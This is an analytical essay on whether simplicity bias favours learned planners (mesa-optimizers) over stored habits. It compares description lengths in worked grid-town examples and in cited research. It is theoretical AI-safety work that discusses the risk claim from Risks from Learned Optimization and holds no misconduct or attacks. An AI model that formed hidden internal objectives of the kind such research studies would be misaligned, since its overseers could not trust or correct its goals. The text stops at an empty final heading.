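# When one shared planner describes many agents in fewer bits than separate habits

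## Predicting agents and counting bits

A predictor is a model trained to assign probabilities to the next action or word of the agents in its data. Examples include a language model, which learns mostly from text people wrote, and a program that forecasts the next move in recorded chess games. Such a model has to store in its parameters whatever distinguishes one agent's next move from another's. It can store each agent's habits separately, or it can store a single planning procedure with a goal for each agent and compute the moves from those. With many agents, the second option seems to take less space, because the model stores the planning procedure only once.

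We can count bits to find out when a shared planner describes many agents more briefly than separate habits do, and by how much. The answer bears on a claim in AI safety that simplicity bias, the tendency of a training process to prefer simpler models among those that fit the data, pushes training towards models that plan. The best-known form of this claim comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the term *mesa-optimizer* for a trained model that itself searches for outputs that score well on an objective it represents internally. The paper argues that such a model is a compressed form of a complicated policy.

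### Walkers in a town

In a hypothetical town, a record tracks many people's walks, crossing by crossing. A predictor receives the record up to some moment and must assign probabilities to each walker's next turn. Each walker is heading to some place, called the walker's goal. A walker's *policy* is the rule that gives the turn, or the probabilities of the turns, at every crossing, including those where nobody has yet seen that walker.

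A predictor can represent a policy in more than one way. A *habit table* lists what one walker does at each crossing (left at the bakery, straight on at the bridge) without recording the destination. A *planner* takes the destination and a map, compares possible routes and returns the best one it finds. The first step of that route is the predicted turn. A *goal-conditioned heuristic* also takes the destination but doesn't compare routes. One example is "take the street that points most nearly at the destination", which fails when a river blocks the way.

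These representations may agree at every crossing, in which case we can't use a record of turns to tell them apart. Hubinger and colleagues therefore define an optimizer by the algorithm running inside it. They point out that a bottle cap keeps water in the bottle without searching for ways to do so. A person did the searching earlier, when looking for a tool that would do the job.

A predictor can share information across agents without using a planner. If hundreds of commuters take the same few routes from the station, the predictor can store those routes once, with an index of who follows which. This *shared library of habits* can save a great deal of space. If the predictor does contain a planner, the planner takes a walker's destination as input and returns the walker's likely turn. This doesn't give the predictor a destination of its own, just as a chess commentator can work out White's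 best move without wanting White to win.

### Prediction loss as a number of bits

Suppose a sender and a receiver have the same predictor, and the sender wants to transmit the walkers' turns. The sender saves space by giving short codewords to likely turns and long ones to unlikely turns. With the best code, a turn to which the predictor gave probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits. A turn with probability 0.9 takes about 0.15 bits, one with probability 1/4 takes 2 bits, and one with probability 0.01 takes about 6.6 bits. These lengths can be fractional because the sender encodes a long run of turns together, so rounding adds at most one bit to the whole run. The total number of bits is the logarithmic loss that engineers minimize when they train a language model.

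Grünwald (2004), in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, explains that every code corresponds to a probability distribution, and every distribution to a code, because short codewords and high probabilities are both scarce. There are only two strings of one bit and four of two bits, so few outcomes can have short codewords. Probabilities must sum to one, so at most two outcomes can have a probability of 1/2 or more, and at most four can have 1/4 or more.

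### The two-part code

The receiver does not get the predictor for free. A *two-part code* charges for it. The sender first transmits the model, H, and then the data, D, with the model's help, and the total description length is

L(H) + L(D | H).

A coin that lands heads 20 times in 100 tosses shows how the two terms trade off. The model "the coin is fair" takes almost no bits to state, but encoding the tosses then takes one bit each, or 100 bits in all. The model "heads has probability 0.20" takes about 6.7 bits to state, because it picks one of 101 whole percentages. Under that model each head takes 2.32 bits and each tail 0.32, so the tosses take 72.2 bits and the total is 78.9. A third model, the equivalent of a habit table, lists all 100 outcomes in order. The tosses then need no further bits, but the list itself takes 100, as many as the fair-coin model.

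The 27.8 extra bits that the fair-coin model needs for the tosses are its *misfit cost*, the bits added because a model predicts the data imperfectly. Misfit cost grows with the amount of data, but the number of bits needed to state the model does not. After 10 tosses with 2 heads, the biased-coin model takes 13.9 bits in total, against 10 for the fair coin. At that rate of heads, it takes fewer bits than the fair-coin model only after about 24 tosses.

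Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested whether neural networks behave in this way. They trained image classifiers on handwritten digits that also carried a colour and a small watermark, both related to the label. For each cue, they estimated the bits needed to describe a model that uses it and the bits needed to encode the labels with that model. They then predicted the training set size at which a network should switch from one cue to another. Predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. With little data, the shortest description often used a crude shortcut such as the colour, and Marty and colleagues note that with very few examples it can be plain memorization. By the same reasoning, a habit table can be the right choice for a predictor that has seen only a few streets' worth of walking. However, each of their candidate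 models relied on a single cue, and real predictors can mix several.

### The prequential code

For a large network the first term of the two-part code is awkward, because somebody has to decide how precisely to write down millions of parameters. The *prequential code* (short for "predictive sequential") avoids the decision. Sender and receiver agree on a learning procedure in advance. The sender encodes the first item with the untrained learner's probabilities. Both then update the learner on that item, the sender encodes the second item with the updated probabilities, and so on to the end. The total is the learner's loss on each new item, added up:

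L_preq = Σᵢ −log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

Nobody ever transmits the parameters. The receiver ends up with them anyway, having repeated the same training on the same items.

For the coin, the learner can use Laplace's rule and estimate the probability of heads as (heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2). The first toss takes 1 bit to encode. If it is tails, a second tail has probability 2/3 and takes 0.58 bits. A sequence of 100 tosses with 20 heads takes 75.5 bits in total, whatever the order. Without the added 1 and 2, the estimate would be the raw frequency, so after two tails heads would have probability zero and the first head would take infinitely many bits.

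The 75.5 bits are 3.3 more than the 72.2 a learner would have needed if it had known the bias from the start. This difference, the *regret*, is roughly the number of bits it took to learn the model. On a graph of loss against items seen, the regret is the area between the curve and the level where the curve settles, so Marty and colleagues can describe a simple model as one that a learner picks up quickly. The regret depends on the learner as well as the data, so *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) treats it as the information in a dataset relative to a learning algorithm.

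The method gives short codes with real networks. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) used a network to encode the labels of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, in 4.10 kilobits, about 2 per cent of their uncompressed size. The network reached 99.5 per cent accuracy on test images. Estimating a model's own description length from its loss curve is less well justified. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses nearly the same subtraction and describes it as not rigorous. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave it a stronger justification for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly. They proved that, under a further condition they could not check directly, the expected regret is at least as large as the description length of the trained parameters.

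*In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, 2024) studies models that improve their predictions as they read a series of examples, with no change to their weights. The loss that such a model accumulates over a series is exactly a prequential code length, with the model as the learner, so training on many series shortens the average code. A predictor that reads the turns of many walkers, one walker at a time, is such a model. Its weights store what helps predict all the walkers, whether a planner or a library of habits, and its temporary activations store what it has inferred so far from the current walker's record, perhaps the destination.

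The receiver also needs the learner, so the total description length is the prequential code length plus the bits needed to describe the learner. Ordinary gradient descent is a short program, so it adds a negligible number of bits. But when the learner is a network whose weights already contain a planner or ten thousand routes, describing it accounts for most of the bits in question, and comparing losses alone would miss them.

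Elmoznino and colleagues trained Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, on 10,000 synthetic tasks for each kind of problem. One version learned to predict examples it had not yet read, and an otherwise identical version learned to reproduce examples it had already read. The first predicted new examples better after short series, and the two did equally well after long ones. But training a network on a code length does not guarantee that it finds a short code. On the code-breaking game Mastermind, a small network trained from scratch by gradient descent overtook the sequence model once it had enough data. GPT-4o, given the rules and some examples, did worse than a baseline that repeated the frequencies of past answers.

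### Kolmogorov complexity

All these code lengths depend on the code or learner chosen. The theoretical ideal behind them is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that prints a given object and then halts. A short program can compute a million digits of π, so their complexity is low. The results of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the list of results can print them.

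No program can compute this quantity for every object. It also depends on the programming language, though for any two general-purpose languages the difference is at most a constant, the length of a translator from one to the other. Elmoznino and colleagues think worries about this constant are often overblown, since reasonable languages have short translators. Grünwald warns that on small samples the choice of model may depend on arbitrary details of syntax. His warning is somewhat relevant to planners. A planner takes almost no bits to describe in a language with a built-in command for finding routes, but otherwise the description must include the whole procedure. For a neural network, the architecture and training procedure serve as the language.

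Kolmogorov complexity also ignores running time. A program that tries every possible route through a large town counts as short, even though it might not finish within the age of the universe. A real predictor has to produce its predictions within a fixed amount of computation.

### Why fewer bits tend to go with better prediction

A short description would be a mere matter of tidiness if it had no connection with new cases. The connection comes from counting. Take a rule that would be wrong on a fraction ε of new cases. Its chance of getting *m* independent cases all right by luck is (1 − ε)ᵐ. There are at most 2ᴸ rules with descriptions of up to *L* bits, in a code fixed beforehand. So the chance that any rule that bad, with a description that short, survives all *m* cases is at most

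2ᴸ × (1 − ε)ᵐ.

With 1,000 cases, a 10 per cent error rate and descriptions of up to 100 bits, this bound is below one in a quadrillion. With descriptions of up to 200 bits, it exceeds one and guarantees nothing, because there are so many long rules that one may fit by accident. A walker's successive turns are hardly independent, so these numbers do not apply to the town, but shorter descriptions still give stronger guarantees there.

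For trained networks, the evidence is mostly correlational. Yang and colleagues computed the prequential regret of 540 image classifiers that differed in depth and training settings, and found that it had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between each network's training and test performance. An older estimate of how much information the weights hold about the training data correlated at 0.25 with the gap in loss and 0.08 with the gap in classification errors. Yang and colleagues have not tried language data or Transformers.

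This argument does not require the world to be simple. Grünwald calls the preference for short descriptions a strategy, which can be clever or stupid but not true or false, and following it leads to more complex models as data accumulate. The guarantee is the same for a short habit table as for a planner of the same length, so it does not favour planners as such. It covers only new cases from the same source, and walkers in another town are a different source.

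### Two senses of "amortize"

In the description-length argument for planners, amortizing means spreading the bits needed to describe a planner over the many goals it serves. A planner that takes 5,000 bits to describe adds 5,000 bits per goal if it serves one walker, but only 5 if it serves a thousand walkers bound for a thousand different places.

Machine learning usually uses "amortization" in a different sense, to mean training a network on the results of many expensive searches so that it can output a result directly, without a new search. For example, a network trained on a route planner's answers might learn to output the next turn immediately. This training spreads out computing time, and it produces heuristics or habits instead of a planner.

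Using one planner for many goals saves bits but adds running time to every prediction. Learning the planner's answers instead reduces running time, though it may take many more bits if no short rule captures those answers. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on running time to favour precomputed heuristics over search.

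## The comparison in bits, with a worked example

Suppose a predictor has to describe N agents with G different goals between them. Each agent may face S situations with A possible actions in each, so a habit table for one agent takes T = S × log₂ A bits. Stating a goal takes g bits, usually far fewer than T. The predictor can describe the agents in four ways.

Separate habit tables take T bits per agent. A shared library of habits takes T bits for each of the G distinct goals, plus log₂ G bits per agent to index that agent's goal. The library works only if agents with the same goal behave alike. A goal-conditioned heuristic's rule takes H bits, and a planner and its world model together take P bits. The heuristic and the planner each also need a list of the goals and the same index as the library.

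| Description | Shared bits | Bits per distinct goal | Bits per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate habit tables | none | none | T |
| Shared library of habits | none | T | log₂ G |
| Goal-conditioned heuristic | H | g | log₂ G |
| Planner | P | g | log₂ G |

Each total also includes misfit. If nearly every agent has its own goal, the index is pointless and the predictor can attach a goal directly to each agent. The planner's total is then P + N × g, plus misfit.

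### A town of 100 crossings

In this example, a walker can move north, south, east or west on a 10 by 10 grid of crossings, with walls between some of them. The figures below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them in a trained network.

A habit table lists one of four moves for each of 100 crossings, which takes 100 × 2 = 200 bits. A destination is one of 100 crossings, so it takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits. We assume that the planner and the map take 1,600 bits together. The map uses 180 of these, one for each pair of neighbouring crossings, to record whether a wall separates them. The other 1,420 bits, about 178 bytes, leave room for a short search routine in a terse programming language. We also assume that every walker takes a shortest route, and that the walkers and the planner choose between equally short routes by the same rule, so neither the tables nor the planner needs extra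 bits for misfit.

If every walker has a different destination, describing eight walkers takes 1,600 bits with separate tables and 1,653 with the planner. With nine walkers, the tables take 1,800 bits and the planner 1,660, so the planner gives the shorter description for nine or more walkers. With 100 walkers, the tables take 20,000 bits and the planner 2,264.

For the general case, let m be the planner's misfit cost per agent. The planner takes fewer bits than the tables when P + N(g + m) < N × T, which means

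N > P / (T − g − m).

The break-even number of agents is the number of shared bits divided by the number of bits saved per agent. In the example, it is 1,600 / 193.36, or about 8.3. If m is at least T − g, there is no saving per agent, and the planner doesn't shorten the description for any number of agents.

Doubling the shared description to 3,200 bits moves the break-even point only to 17 walkers. The saving of 193 bits per walker is a high estimate, because it leaves out any preferences walkers have between equally short routes. On a grid without walls, 81 of the 100 crossings lie outside the destination's row and column, and each of them offers two equally good moves. Recording one walker's fixed preferences at those crossings takes 81 bits, which cuts the saving to about 112 bits. With the original shared description of 1,600 bits, that raises the break-even point to 15 walkers.

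The other reason is that a full table often takes more bits than a habit needs. "Walk to the edge of town and follow it clockwise" takes far fewer than 200 bits. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write short Python programs that might explain an agent's recent moves, and weights each program by how well it fits them. In a grid world with ten scripted agents, these programs predicted the next move more accurately than a method that infers an agent's beliefs and goals and predicts its actions from them. They also did better on people who acted out the ten scripts. Scripted behaviour suits this approach, but the programs also gave the best predictions for language-model agents doing unscripted chores in a simulated household. Human observers still did better than the programs on some goal-directed tasks, such as moving all the pink blocks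 into a corner. The paper measured accuracy, not bits, so we can't tell from it how long the programs would have to be in a code like the one above. If programs of 40 bits could capture the walkers' routes, the planner would need 48 walkers to break even instead of 9.

### The same calculation for computer programs

Programmers face this trade-off when they move repeated code into a function. The function takes up space once, and each use of it saves some. *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (Bowers, Olausson and colleagues, 2022) describes Stitch, a tool that searches a collection of programs for fragments worth turning into functions. Roughly, it looks for the fragment with the highest score when its size is multiplied by the number of places that can use it.

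Their running example has three short arithmetic programs, each of which adds 3 to a product of two numbers. A function can do this given the two numbers. If we count only symbols, the body of the function takes five and each use saves two, so the function shortens the total from the third use (5 / 2 = 2.5). There are three uses, so the net saving is 3 × 2 − 5 = 1 symbol.

A shared library does not always make the total description shorter. *Leroy* (2024) applies Stitch's method to 122 small Python programs from a compiler course. The programs shrank by a factor of 1.04, but with the library included the collection was 1.2 per cent larger than before. This was close to a worst case for sharing, because the programs averaged seven lines and had little repetition. *Library learning with e-graphs on jazz harmony* (2026) reports a more favourable case. It compares one library for a whole set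 of harmonic analyses with a separate library for each piece. Both reduced the size of the analyses from 87 to 27 or 28, but a piece's share of the common library took 31 to store, while a library of its own took 47. The totals were therefore 58 with the common library and 75 with separate ones.

### Many agents with few goals

Now suppose 1,000 walkers have only 5 destinations between them. Separate tables take 200,000 bits. The library takes 1,000 bits for five tables and 2,322 for the index, about 3,320 in all. The planner takes 1,600 bits, plus 33 for the five destinations and the same 2,322 for the index, which comes to 3,955.

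The library description is 633 bits shorter than the planner description. The difference would be the same for a million walkers with the same set of goals, because the index takes the same space in both descriptions. Without the index, the planner takes P + G × g bits and the library takes G × T, where G is the number of distinct goals. The planner description is therefore shorter only when G is greater than P / (T − g), which again means at least nine distinct goals.

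The comparison with separate tables makes the planner look much better than it is, because most of the 200,000 bits in those tables are copies of the same five tables. The planner reduces the total to 3,955 bits, but the library reduces it slightly further without any planning.

An index entry can describe a walker in 2.3 bits, fewer than a destination needs, only because the library already contains the few habit tables in use. An index that could point to any possible table would need 200 bits per walker. The philosopher Daniel Dennett makes a similar point in *Real Patterns* (1991) about pictures made of 900 black or white dots. A sender could transmit a whole picture as a single letter if the receiver already had the picture on file under that letter. But a system with a name for every possible picture would need names of up to 900 bits, no shorter than a list of the dots.

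### Adding the heuristic

On a grid without walls, a walker can always take a shortest route to the destination by following the rule "move along your row to the destination's column, then along the column". The walker doesn't need a map or have to compare routes. If the rule takes 100 bits, it is a shorter description than the planner for any number of walkers, because both use the same number of bits to specify the destinations.

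Walls make the rule wrong at some crossings. Suppose that correcting it takes 25 bits per destination. The heuristic still takes fewer bits than tables from the first walker on. The planner takes 1,500 more shared bits than the heuristic and saves 25 per destination, so it needs more than 60 destinations to come out ahead. The totals in bits for three versions of the town are:

| Description | 9 walkers, 9 destinations | 100 walkers, 100 destinations | 1,000 walkers, 5 destinations |
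|---|---|---|---|
| Separate habit tables | 1,800 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Shared library of habits | 1,800 | 20,000 | 3,322 |
| Goal-conditioned heuristic | 385 | 3,264 | 2,580 |
| Planner | 1,660 | 2,264 | 3,955 |

In the first two versions each walker has its own table, so the library needs no index. With nine walkers, the planner takes fewer bits than the tables, but the heuristic takes less than a quarter as many as the planner. The planner is the shortest description only in the version with 100 destinations, and that depends on the assumption that correcting the heuristic takes 25 bits per destination. At 15 bits or fewer, the heuristic would be at least as short as the planner.

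### Who pays for the map

The 1,600 bits include both the map and the planning procedure. A predictor may need the map anyway, for example to know which turns are possible or to predict people who are wandering without a destination. In that case, the planner adds only 1,420 bits. In such a small town this barely changes the break-even point, because a known map also shortens the habit tables, whose entries then only need to specify one of the open directions.

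The size of the map matters much more in a real city. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a street map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Suppose each street leaves an intersection in one of eight compass directions. Marking which directions have a street takes 8 bits per intersection, and identifying the intersection at the other end takes about 12.2 bits per street, so the map takes about 156,000 bits. A habit table for one destination takes 3 bits per intersection, or 13,740 bits.

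If the planner's total includes the map, and the procedure still takes 1,420 bits, the planner takes fewer bits than separate tables once there are 12 destinations. If the predictor already has the map, a table only has to choose among the streets that exist, and takes roughly 2,300 to 5,100 bits depending on how the streets are distributed. This is more than the planning procedure plus one destination, so the planner takes fewer bits from the first destination on. These figures are rough, because a more efficient code would shorten both the map and the tables. But they show that the extra bits the planner needs can fall by a factor of about 100 when something else requires the map.

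Baxter (2019), in *A Bayesian/Information Theoretic Model of Bias Learning*, derives a general version of this result. He considers a learner faced with *n* related tasks, such as recognizing *n* different faces, that draw on some common structure. For large *n*, the information needed per task is approximately

a + b × (log n) / n,

where *a* is the amount a learner would need per task if it already knew the common structure, and *b* depends on how many dimensions that structure has. The second term shrinks as the tasks multiply, much as the planner's shared cost per agent, P / N, shrinks with more agents. The logarithm appears because with more tasks it is worth specifying the common structure more precisely. If the learner knows the structure from the start, there is no advantage in learning the tasks together. Likewise, a predictor that already has both the map and the planning procedure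 needs only a goal for each agent, whether there is one agent or a thousand.

*A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2011) gives a related upper bound for a network that learns n tasks with W shared weights and k further weights for each task. The number of examples needed per task grows at most like k + W / n. Sharing therefore helps most when W is much larger than k, as P is much larger than g in the town. Both results apply to any common structure, including a library of habits.

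Vafa and colleagues tested whether Transformers learn a map when trained to predict a taxi's next turn from its origin, destination and earlier turns. Nearly all the predicted turns were legal, but a street map reconstructed from the models' routes contained impossible streets and flyovers, and performance broke down when they forced detours. They concluded that the models were far from having recovered the map of Manhattan.

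Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the network trained on random walks. They concluded instead that its illegal turns came mostly from errors in tracking the taxi's position, not from errors in its map. They could decode 99.6 per cent of intersections from the activations with at least 90 per cent accuracy, and the network's representation of an intersection gave exactly the right set of legal moves in 99.4 per cent of cases.

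To choose among legal turns, the network used what Beckmann and colleagues call a *goal compass*, a representation of the destination's direction that makes turns towards it more probable. When they removed the compass, the turns remained legal but the taxi became much worse at reaching distant destinations. In this report's terms, the network learned a map and a goal-conditioned heuristic but does not use the map to plan, since the compass does not compare routes. However, it was trained on random walks that meandered and often overshot the destination. A shortest-route planner would have predicted these routes badly, so the result is weak evidence of what a network would learn from taxis that take the shortest route.

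### Goals as a form of compression

Dennett uses the term *intentional stance* for predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The alternative, which he calls the *physical stance*, is to predict the system from its physical state and the laws of physics. In *Real Patterns*, he connects the intentional stance with compression. He argues that a pattern exists in some data if a description of the data is shorter than a list of every bit.

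Dennett's main example is set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. In principle, one could build a computer that plays chess out of around ten trillion of these cells. An observer who knows that the computer is playing chess can predict its next move by looking for a good one. Without that knowledge, the observer would have to use the rule to calculate the states of trillions of cells over a few hundred thousand generations. Dennett thinks the intentional stance saves us about as much calculation when we predict one another.

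The saving in Dennett's comparison is enormous because the alternative is a physical simulation. A habit table would also be far shorter than a physical simulation, so the comparison does not settle whether a planner is shorter than a library of habits. Dennett also lets the observer choose between a compact description with many errors and a longer one with fewer, depending on how much the errors matter in practice and how much calculation each description requires. A two-part code fixes this trade-off by counting one bit of model the same as one bit of misfit.

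Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice of stance into a calculation. They describe a single system either as a *device*, with a direct mapping from inputs to outputs, or as an *agent*, with a goal that its actions tend to achieve. Let M_d be the average probability that all the device descriptions give to the observed actions, weighted by how plausible each description was beforehand. Let M_g be the corresponding average over goals. If agents and devices are equally likely at the outset, Bayes' rule gives

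P(agent | actions) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

The description lengths are −log₂ M_g and −log₂ M_d bits, so if the agent description is 10 bits shorter, the system is about 1,000 times as likely to be an agent as a device.

In the experiment, a triangle moves around a grid world with walls and four coloured balloons. Each agent description gives the triangle one of four goals, one for each balloon. For each goal, a standard calculation finds the best moves from every position. The agent model assumes that the triangle makes one of these moves most of the time and errs at some unknown rate, and it averages over the possible rates. In the device descriptions, each move depends only on the triangle's last move and on what is directly in front of it, which can be a wall, an empty cell or one of the four balloons. This gives 4 × 6 = 24 contexts with four possible moves in each, so a complete device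 table takes 48 bits, while a goal takes 2. The device model learns the moves in each context as they occur, using Laplace's rule for four outcomes instead of two, so it doesn't have to encode the whole table at the start.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a handful of paths chosen to illustrate different kinds of behaviour. Converted from natural logarithms to bits, the description lengths were:

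| Path | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 26 | 16 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 121 | 104 |
| Towards the magenta balloon, then to the green one | 93 | 44 |
| 100 random moves | 204 | 208 |

A system that turned whenever it met a wall was also clearly classified as a device. The detour on the way to the blue balloon added many bits to the agent description, but it remained shorter than the device description. The path that changed direction needed an agent model that allows the goal to change, because with one fixed goal the agent description took 133 bits, more than the device description. For the random moves, neither description was shorter than listing the moves at 2 bits each.

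These paths were demonstrations, and the totals for agents leave out the planner and the map. Orseau and colleagues say that agents get the Bellman equation "for free". This equation calculates the value of each move from the values of the moves that can follow it. The comparison therefore suits an observer who already knows how to plan. If we added the 1,600 bits from the town example, every path in the table would take fewer bits to describe as a device than as an agent. The run to the magenta balloon saves 9.9 bits as an agent, so 162 savings of that size would be needed to offset the planner.

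Later work has mostly refined the way a goal predicts behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) evaluates how accurately a given goal predicts a system's actions when the system's level of competence can vary, which covers only the misfit cost. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) discusses a version of the mixture of agents in which goals with longer descriptions get less weight. This version counts the length of the goals' descriptions, but still not the planner's. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) gives a mathematical account of when a system can count as optimal for some goal, but acknowledges that this account does not capture Dennett's point that the intentional stance is more useful for some systems than for others.

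A short description in terms of a goal also doesn't show that a system plans. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. The network plays well even without the program's search over future moves. A mechanical description of it lists a vast number of weights, while the goal "win at Go" is very short. A predictor might therefore use a planner to describe an agent that has only habits, if those habits serve a goal.

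### The interpreter that many agents share

Orseau and colleagues also consider an ideal version of the device model that includes every possible program and gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ). Some of these programs consist of an *interpreter* followed by a goal. The interpreter reads the goal, works out the best actions and outputs them. Any agent can then be described as a device with a program of this kind, so

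L(as a device) ≤ L(as an agent) + c,

where c is the length of the interpreter in bits. The interpreter is the same whatever the goal, so c doesn't depend on which agent we describe.

So describing a single system as an agent can never save more than c bits. Orseau and colleagues treat this as a weakness of the ideal model, since it limits how sharply the model can separate agents from devices.

With many agents, c decides the comparison because it is P, the number of bits in the planner that all the agents share. In the town, describing one walker with an interpreter and a destination takes 1,607 bits, while a habit table takes 200. If the predictor describes each walker separately, the table is always shorter, and a thousand walkers take 200,000 bits. If it describes all the walkers in one program, it needs only one copy of the interpreter, and each further destination adds 6.64 bits. Including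 the interpreter then saves bits once there are nine or more destinations, at least when habit tables are the only alternative.

The bound depends on ignoring running time. Orseau and colleagues note that it becomes much weaker under a *speed prior*, which gives less weight to programs that take longer to run.

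## How the variety of goals changes the result

In the town of 100 crossings, the planner gives a shorter description than a library of habit tables only when the walkers have at least nine distinct destinations, however many walkers there are. The number of walkers needed to reach nine depends on how they choose their destinations.

If each walker picks a destination at random, ten walkers have 9.6 different destinations on average. If 95 per cent of walkers head for the station and the others pick at random among the remaining crossings, a group needs about 167 walkers to average nine different destinations.

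### Goals that call for the same actions

Adding destinations gives the planner less of an advantage when the new destinations hardly change what people do. Suppose a river with a single bridge runs through the town, and all the destinations are among the ten crossings on the far side. At the other 90 crossings, every walker makes the same moves towards the bridge, so the library can store those moves once, in 180 bits. Each destination then needs only ten entries of its own, or 20 bits.

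With all ten destinations, this library takes 380 bits and the planner takes 1,633. Ten complete tables would take 2,000 bits, because they store the way to the bridge ten times.

In general, let s be the share of situations in which every goal calls for the same action. With T bits for a full table, g for a goal and P for the planner with its map, the planner takes fewer bits than the library when the number of distinct goals G satisfies

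G > (P − sT) / ((1 − s)T − g),

provided that (1 − s)T is larger than g. With the bridge, s is 0.9 and the planner would need 86 destinations, but only ten exist. If the river divides the town in half and the destinations are among the 50 crossings on the far side, 16 destinations are enough.

Shared routines also help with goals that have several parts. Suppose each walker has errands at three crossings and does them in the order that makes the walk shortest. A habit table now needs an entry for every combination of a crossing and a set of errands still to do. There are seven such sets, so the table takes 1,400 bits. If comparing orders adds 200 bits to the planner, the planner takes 1,800 bits, plus 17.3 bits per walker to specify the three crossings. With two or more walkers, the shared description is shorter than separate tables.

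A better library stores the way to each of the 100 crossings once, in 20,000 bits, and describes a walker by an ordered list of three crossings. The list takes 19.9 bits, only 2.6 more than the planner needs. The planner therefore saves bits almost entirely in the shared part of the description, and this saving disappears if few places are worth visiting. With eight shops, walkers can have 56 different sets of three errands, but the library needs only eight routines, which take 1,600 bits. The library is then shorter than the planner for up to 77 walkers.

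### Different methods of choosing

So far, every walker has taken the shortest route. If some walkers choose routes in a completely different way, a shortest-route planner describes them badly, and the predictor needs another procedure for them. Suppose 100 walkers with 100 destinations are divided evenly among several methods, and each method needs its own 1,420-bit procedure but can use the same map. The total is 2,264 bits with one method, about 19,700 with 13, and about 21,100 with 14. Separate habit tables take 20,000 bits, so they are shorter once there are 14 methods.

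A library of habits also grows when methods differ, because two walkers with the same destination may need different tables. If walkers use three methods and each method serves the same eight destinations, the library needs 24 tables, or 4,800 bits. Describing the walkers as planners takes 4,493 bits, which covers three procedures, the map and eight destinations. Whether the planner description is shorter therefore depends on the number of goals per method, and in this town each method has to serve about eight.

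Some apparent differences in method are differences in goals. A walker who avoids hills can use the same search with a higher penalty for steep streets. Marking the steep streets on the map takes 180 bits, and recording how much each walker dislikes them might take 4 bits per walker. But a walker who turns left at every opportunity doesn't need the search.

### The N-instance model

Hubinger and colleagues offer a small mathematical model of why varied environments favour search. In their model, N and P have different meanings from those above:

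- N is the number of different instances in an environment. Each instance requires a completely distinct policy.
- P is the optimization power of the training process, in bits. One bit is enough to halve the set of policies under consideration, and P is roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
- x is the optimization power that the trained model applies to each instance by searching when it runs.
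- f(x) is the part of P that training must spend to produce a model capable of x bits of search.

Training spends the remaining P − f(x) bits on tuning the model's behaviour directly, and has to divide them among N instances. The model's own search deals only with the instance at hand, so each instance gets all x bits. Hubinger and colleagues assume that training arrives at the value of x that gives each instance the most optimization power in total:

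x* = arg max [(P − f(x)) / N + x], with f(x) no larger than P.

For example, if f(x) = x² and P = 10,000, the expression in brackets has slope 1 − 2x/N, which is zero at x = N/2. But x can't exceed 100, because at x = 100 search uses the whole budget.

| Instances (N) | Search per instance (x*) | Tuning per instance | Total per instance | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 495 | 505 | 500 |
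| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

Search adds almost nothing with 20 instances, but with 200 it doubles the total, and training does no tuning. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with evolution, which has to spread its optimization power over many situations, so plants have simple policies, whereas animals with nervous systems can work out what to do in their current situation.

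With f(x) = x², a little search adds very few bits, so some search shortens the total description even with a single instance. But a planner needs a certain amount of machinery before it can do anything. If we add a fixed 2,500 bits for any search, then search shortens the description only with more than 100 instances. This threshold corresponds to the break-even point in the town.

The model also assumes that tuning for one instance is useless in all the others. Suppose instead each bit of tuning for one instance is worth 0.05 bits in every other. With 200 instances, x* falls from 100 to about 9, and it never rises above 10 however many instances we add. As in the bridge example, the result depends heavily on the instances being "completely distinct". Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that N is somewhat vague, since one could divide the same environment into instances at several levels.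 The ten destinations across the river could count as ten instances or as barely more than one.

A further assumption is that f doesn't depend on N. Hubinger and colleagues justify this by saying that optimization is a general algorithm that looks the same in any environment, though they accept that f will depend on N to some extent. The assumption is plausible when the instances are new destinations in one town, because the planner and map stay the same. It is much less plausible if each instance is a new town whose map the model has to store, or if each instance calls for a different search method.

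We can test how much this matters by letting the resources needed to produce a searcher grow with the number of instances, N. If f(x) = x² × N/20, the requirement is the same as before at N = 20 but ten times as high at N = 200, and x* is 10 at both values. Search still provides a larger share of the total at N = 200 (18 per cent, compared with 2 per cent at N = 20), but only because each instance gets less tuning. If the requirement grows with the square root of N instead, x* at N = 200 is about 32. In this model, variety therefore favours more search only if the resources needed to produce a searcher grow more slowly than the number of instances.

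Even if we grant all its assumptions, the toy model measures optimization power, not description length. It finds the best performance for a fixed training budget, whereas the town calculation finds the fewest bits needed to describe a fixed behaviour. The x bits of search come from computation repeated in every instance and take up no space in the description. The toy model also leaves out the bits needed to state a goal, so we can't convert an x* of 100 into a number of bits saved.

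### From plan libraries to planners

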